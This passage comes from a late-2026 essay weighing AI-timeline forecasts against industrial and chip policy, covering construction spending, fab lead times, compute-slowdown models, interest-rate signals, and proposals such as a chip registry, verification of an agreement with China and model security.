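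Comparing construction spending alone is fairer. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. That is about 27 times the figure for machinery factories, which the Census Bureau's monthly release doesn't list separately. The imbalance is still very large, but much smaller than the comment suggests.

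Construction spending on factories of all kinds still exceeds spending on data centres, but the gap is narrowing as factory spending falls and data centre spending rises. *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts private factory construction at an annual rate of $167.2 billion, down 17.9 percent from a year earlier. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) reports a further fall in October.

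The same reader thinks the two trends are connected, because data centres and factories need the same electricians, transformers and grid connections, and data centres can pay more. Some evidence supports this. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a builders' association, told Obando that other construction projects are "being held back". Obando (2026) also reports, in *Data centers fueled a building boom. Now it’s a fight for capital*, that manufacturers have less access to capital because data-centre developers are borrowing so much. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* shows that private non-residential construction other than data centres fell 7.9 percent in the year to June.

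But factory construction was already falling for other reasons. In late 2025, another builders' economist, Anirban Basu, blamed trade policy and the end of the largest projects supported by the CHIPS Act (quoted in Construction Executive's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Remained Stagnant in October*). Factory building had been unusually high, so some decline was likely even without a data-centre boom. The boom has probably made the decline worse, but it isn't possible to tell from the construction figures by how much.

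Data centres also create demand for power infrastructure that other industries will need. Private spending on power construction rose 12.1 percent in the year to September. If high prices persuade manufacturers to build more transformer and turbine factories, those factories could later supply other industries. For the next few years, though, that extra capacity won't help a machine-tool company that can't get a transformer. The Carnegie proposal to support production of scarce grid equipment would help such a company more directly than a subsidy for its own building.

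### Whether industrial policy wastes talent

Austin Vernon, the blogger whose solar estimate Patel cited, thinks most industrial policy does harm. In *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, he writes that American companies are good at making large quantities of the same thing but bad at small orders. Even a small order needs someone to prepare a quote, program a machine and send a bill, and American office workers are expensive. He argues that almost all active policies make this worse by drawing talented people into the wrong work, and that the government should concentrate on speeding up approvals and certification.

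He also uses this to explain China's lead in robots. A robot arm saves the wages of an hourly worker but needs programmers and technicians. These workers are scarce and well paid in the United States, while China has many engineers who will do the work for much less. A subsidy for American robot arms would therefore increase demand for the programmers and technicians that factories already struggle to hire.

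Vernon would rather use software to automate the office work. SendCutSend, an American company with about 350 employees, lets customers upload a design for a metal part and get an instant price, and delivers within days. He says that shops making small batches often use their machines only 10 to 20 percent of the time, and that software could bring this close to 100 percent. If he is right, these shops could make five to ten times as much with the machines they already have.

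It works best for custom parts, where machines sit idle for lack of orders. It wouldn't help much with advanced chips or rare-earth magnets, because the United States has too few plants that make them. Vernon's case against robot arms also weakens if AI can program them. He accepts that software will make programming easier, but still expects automating office work to bring a better return. If AI made programming almost free, however, a country with few robot arms would have less equipment for AI to program.

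The CHIPS Act's record gives some support to his complaint about policy. The Commerce Department spent two years setting up a research centre, then closed it, and the centre's operator had to lay off all its staff. The factory grants look better, since the companies have met their contractual deadlines, but nobody can observe how many of the factories they would have built without the money.

### What allies and China could supply

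The United States doesn't have to make everything itself. Japanese and German companies already make the best ball screws and reducers, and expanding their factories would probably be quicker than building a new American industry. Rhodium Group argues that China's dependence on foreign markets gives a group of allies an opportunity. The allies could agree to buy from one another, which would give new suppliers enough customers to survive.

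Allied production is a weaker answer for advanced chips because Taiwan makes most of them. A purchase agreement with TSMC wouldn't help if a blockade stopped shipments from Taiwan. Fabs in Arizona, Japan or Germany would reduce that risk, and for this purpose being outside Taiwan matters more than being in the United States.

Solar panels are the strongest case for buying from China. The $31.7 billion awarded in CHIPS grants would buy nearly 400 gigawatts of panels at 8 cents per watt. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, they would generate about 100 gigawatts on average, more than American data centres are expected to use in 2030. Installation would cost several times as much as the panels, and the system would need batteries, but American workers could do much of that work. Panels last about 25 years, so if China stopped selling them, the United States would still have electricity from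 those already installed, whereas a country that imports fuel loses its supply within weeks or months of a cutoff.

The argument is less convincing for an economy that runs on solar power and doubles every year. Such an economy would have to install as many new panels each year as it already had, so an embargo would quickly hold back its growth. Handmer thinks a crash programme could create a complete American solar industry in two years, but a two-year interruption would be very costly to such an economy. Buying cheap panels now while keeping a small, expandable domestic industry that includes cell production would insure against an embargo for much less than replacing all imports.

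### Investments that suit both pictures

Power supply, electrical transformers, and faster permits and grid connections are useful whichever picture is right, since data centres and automated factories both need them. Faster permits and grid connections are also cheap enough to be worth having even if AI progress slows down.

Chip production is also useful in both cases, since AI research and robots depend on chips. The same is true of memory, packaging and protection against losing Taiwan's chip supply.

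The case for large data centres depends more on the view that software drives AI progress. If better models bring only modest gains without robots and factories, much of this year's spending will have gone into chips that lose value within a few years. The power connections and buildings would keep more of their value.

The case for investing in magnets, actuators, machine tools and solar factories depends mainly on the hardware-led picture. If a software lead proves decisive by itself, the United States could buy most of these later or have AI design replacements. But they cost little compared with data centres. The federal grants and loan for magnets total about $1.6 billion, less than 0.3 percent of what the biggest technology companies are spending this year. At that price, they can be worth buying as insurance even if the hardware-led picture is probably wrong, provided the factories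 open in time to matter.

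## What expecting transformation within a few years changes

Whether a new factory opens in time to matter depends on how soon AI transforms the economy. Well-informed people expect that anywhere from next year to the second half of the century, though they aren't all predicting the same event.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has some of the earliest forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, says that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as AI so capable that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and neither development requires robots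 or new factories.

The group's main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is now about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. The group then extended several trends, such as the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report and the share of research tasks that AI completes. The resulting dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028.

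That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods rely on information from one company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that METR's 80 percent is only a guess. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August, then jumped three months later.

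Others who read the same METR report are a little more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

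Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicts a weaker "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his earlier estimate of 50 percent. He raised it to a provisional 65 percent in November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, about when a chip factory started today would be running well.

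The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed in April and May before METR's report, expects much slower progress. AGI here means a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

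This panel has underestimated short-run progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks at least 80 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. That record favours the earlier dates, but 18 months of results, many of them on benchmarks, are weak evidence about when AI will be able to do every office job.

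### Ege Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who also wrote the Epoch AI essay on broad automation with Matthew Barnett, makes the fullest argument for later dates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30 percent chance that it would take ten years or less.

Erdil used Nvidia's sales as a guide to estimate when AI revenue would reach roughly $20 trillion a year, which is what people worldwide earn in jobs that can be done remotely. If sales kept growing by the same percentage, they would reach that level in seven or eight years. If they kept growing by the same number of dollars, it would take centuries. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation,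 has doubled at most twice since 2000.

He also argued that AI would at first need at least as much computing as the brains of the people it replaced. On his estimate of the brain's processing power, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only about 4 million brains. Like Binder's calculation, that estimate could be off by orders of magnitude. But Erdil also cited evidence that doesn't depend on it. Each H100-equivalent earned about $10,000 a year, close to world output per person, and those earnings hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become far more capable.

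Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since come to expect full automation sooner. He gave 2040 as his median date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026). That is about five years earlier than his 2025 estimate, and the shift is larger if he now includes physical work. He also now gives software-only acceleration a 10 to 20 percent chance over three years, up from the 10 percent or so over a decade that he gave in 2025.

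Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent, and the two agree that this isn't a huge difference. A 20 percent chance of something this large within three years justifies preparing for it. But their medians are more than a decade apart, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

### The odds that a factory opens before AGI

If AGI has the same chance, p, of arriving in each year, a project with a lead time of L years has a probability of (1 − p)^L of opening before AGI. The table applies this formula to lead times from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, using the lower end of the range for the chip factory and the middle of the range for the other projects.

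| Project | Lead time | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | 6 months | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Data centre | 1.5 years | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2.5 years | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| New leading-edge fab | 4 years | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The effect on a fab's useful life is even larger. If the chance of AGI is 5 percent a year, a fab that takes four years to build would average about 16 years of production before AGI, ignoring wear, compared with less than two years if the chance is 20 percent. Someone who believes the higher figure seems to have good reason to buy chips rather than build fabs.

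This conclusion holds only if the fab stops being valuable when AGI arrives. In the hardware-led picture it would stay valuable, because AGI would need factories to make more factories and would have to start with those that already exist. A half-built factory would have value too. If AGI arrived in the third year of a four-year project, a working fab would be about a year away instead of four.

A larger starting stock of machines can speed growth considerably. In the invented economy of 150 machines, only 30 make steel and more machines, and the stock takes about five years to reach 300. With 15 extra machines at the start, all making steel or machines, it takes a little over three. This 10 percent increase saves almost two years because it raises the number of machines doing that work by half. The example exaggerates the effect, but the first doubling in Binder's model is slow for a similar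 reason, so extra capacity in machine-building and electricity would be worth much more than extra capacity in an industry such as furniture.

Some physical assets would keep their value better than others. An automated economy would need power stations, transformers and steel almost regardless of what it made, whereas AGI might soon make a specialised production line obsolete by designing a better one. All of these assets would lose value if AGI could build replacements quickly.

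*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a reply to Erdil by an engineer who builds AI systems, makes the case for fast replacement. Complex equipment is expensive largely because of the skilled labour in its supply chain. A hospital MRI scanner can cost over $1 million because its magnet requires specialised machinery that manufacturers make in small numbers. If AI made skilled labour almost free, such equipment could become much cheaper, and countries could accumulate it faster than any country has before. The reply cites peak growth rates of about 13 percent a year for South Korea's capital stock and 14 percent for China's electricity production. The argument is a good reason to doubt that today's prices would last, but a weaker reason to doubt today's lead times, because more workers or robots can't do much to shorten a test run or the time a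 concrete foundation takes to set.

### How slower compute growth would delay AGI

The calculation also assumes that the date of AGI does not depend on what people build. If progress depends on compute, a shortage of fabs and power stations would delay AGI.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much, using METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments that need compute of their own. After a short adjustment period:

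growth of horizon = k × (growth of training compute + m × growth of experimental compute)

Here k measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and m measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms. If training compute and experiment compute both grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly in method. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, as the model requires. It levelled off somewhat at the top of that range, and the team doesn't consider the test decisive.

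In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, the model's forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay grows to seven years if the AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time, because more of the remaining progress toward that milestone falls in the slow period.

Longer lead times are one reason to expect such a slowdown. A developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips at once, according to Epoch AI, but investment on the scale of $300 billion would require new leading-edge fabs, which take four to five years to build. As budgets grow, developers have to commit money longer before they know whether their previous models earned enough to justify it.

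Progress since then has been faster than the paper's trend. Public models now reach 27 hours, and METR estimates that this doubles every 3.6 months. If a month of work is about 167 hours, models are 2.6 doublings away from it and at this rate would reach it around September 2027, before the slowdown starts. The comparison is loose because METR's newer tasks differ from those in the paper.

Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software acceleration, because their main model assumes that extra research labour achieves nothing without extra compute. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research is evidence against that assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues let labour contribute in an appendix, slower compute growth slows the horizon's growth in the same proportion only if labour growth slows as well.

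The yearly chance of AGI therefore probably changes over time. It may be high while compute is growing quickly and fall if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the decade. For example, if the chance is 30 percent in each of the next three years and 5 percent a year after that, a fab that takes four years to build and is started now has only a 33 percent chance of opening before AGI arrives. But if it does, AGI may still be many years away, and a shortage of chips may be part of the reason. New fabs are therefore most useful if software progress stalls. They would also bring AGI closer, which helps only those who want it sooner.

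### What interest rates would show

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal when they expect transformation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, first in a forum post and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief should raise rates. In the simplest version of the theory:

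real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth of consumption

The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, no extinction risk, θ equal to 1 and normal growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent.

Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low in 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

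Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but poor evidence that they give it no chance. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 20 percent in ten years, the formula would give a 30-year rate of 15 percent. If they gave the jump a 20 percent chance, the rate would be only about 3.7 percent, and at a 50 percent chance it would be 5.2 percent. The rate stays this low because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and nearly all its value comes from those in which people are still poor enough to need the money.

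Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The incentive to save depends on how much people expect to value an extra dollar in the future. If AI brings new goods, such as cures for diseases that money can't cure today, people might value that dollar highly in 2045 even if they are rich by then, and so would want to save for it. The extinction half of the argument is also psychologically doubtful, because someone who expects a catastrophe but sees some chance of surviving it might prefer to keep their savings for that case.

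Competition for wealth could also push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect their wealth to determine their share of the benefits of AI. They accept a lower return on productive capital, such as machines and buildings, in order to own more of it, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. A widening gap between interest rates and the return on capital would be more specific evidence of this competition than a rise in rates alone, which could come from government deficits or heavy borrowing by data-centre developers.

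The test provides little evidence about which picture is right. AI could take over its own research without making ordinary households much richer for years, so someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still be content to hold a low-yielding bond.

### Observations that would separate the two pictures

Other measurements are closer to the mechanisms in dispute.

| Observation | Late 2026 | What it supports |
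|---|---|---|
| Progress not explained by compute | Anthropic's yearly gain on its own index rose from about 15 to 29 points, and METR doesn't attribute this to faster growth in training compute | Software-led, weakly |
| Chip and turbine backlogs | Memory makers have effectively sold out, ASML expects shortages through 2028, and turbines take three to four years | Either |
| Robot output | China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, and the world's stock of robots took six years to double | No industrial feedback loop yet |
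| Gains beyond code | AI tools raised commits by 180 percent but releases by 30 percent | Slow spread, even within software |
| Growth of physical capital | US capital per hour worked has grown about 2.5 percent a year since 1987 | No industrial feedback loop yet |

Chip backlogs get the most news coverage but are the least useful evidence here, because both views predict them. A developer that believes progress comes from software still wants chips to run its AI researchers. A shortage that hit one developer harder than its rivals would be more informative. If that developer's AI models fell behind roughly in proportion to its missing chips, the result would support the model of Whitfill and colleagues. A much smaller lag would suggest that a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle.

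Developers could settle more of these questions by publishing data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Data on that share would help replace surveys in which staff guess how much faster they work with AI.

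Revenue per chip is a good measure of gains beyond software because buying more chips doesn't by itself raise it. Erdil found it flat in 2025 and said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030. A steep rise would suggest that better models can create broad economic value on existing hardware. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that engineers get from AI to forecast automated coding.

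Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and that can control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. In Artificial Analysis's simulation this autumn, no model got any laundry into the washing machine. If he is right about the robots, software will have overcome an obstacle that once looked physical. The number of robot bodies and the supply of actuators would then matter more than they do now.

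### Why some put monitoring and chip policy first

Several people who think AGI is close want governments to do other things before starting an industrial crash programme.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh argues that the United States should prioritise understanding what AI developers are doing and preparing for an agreement with China. He proposes a joint committee of Congress that could hold hearings and demand confidential information from developers. He also wants a registry of the location and owner of every advanced AI chip, and a tested way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones.

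The main reason is a different view of the danger. Marsh thinks a race would probably end with AI that nobody controls, or with a war, and that winning by a larger margin wouldn't remove those risks. An agreement would remove them, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Checking gets harder every year, because there are more chips to find and China makes more of them itself. Some preparations also take time. Converting data centres would require a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, and nobody has trained them.

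Faster software progress adds to the urgency, since it weakens any control based on counting chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years. If it grows tenfold a year, the same run will need 100. A registry can track large data centres much more easily than scattered groups of 100 chips.

How much conversion would slow AI research depends on how much compute limits that research, which is disputed. Approved models in a converted data centre could still do research, but they couldn't test ideas by training new models there.

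Securing AI models and research secrets takes priority over building factories for a similar reason. Christiano argues that developers should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect both, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still developing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A thief can copy a model in hours and gain several months of progress. Nobody can steal a fab that way, so countries whose advantage lies more in software gain more from security.

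Even people who accept short timelines disagree on parts of this programme. Marsh says opinions within the AI Futures Project vary on whether export controls help, since a weaker China might be more willing to make a deal but a stronger America might be less willing. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

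Mowshowitz adds a useful standard, that a plan is bad if it would take too long should AGI arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AGI take longer. A chip registry and better security meet this standard because they could start at once and would still be useful in 2040. A new fab would help little by 2027 but much more by 2040. The two programmes conflict over fabs, because each new fab strengthens a country's position if there is no agreement but adds to the chips that inspectors would have to track if there is one. Power lines and transformers avoid this conflict because they add no chips for inspectors to find.
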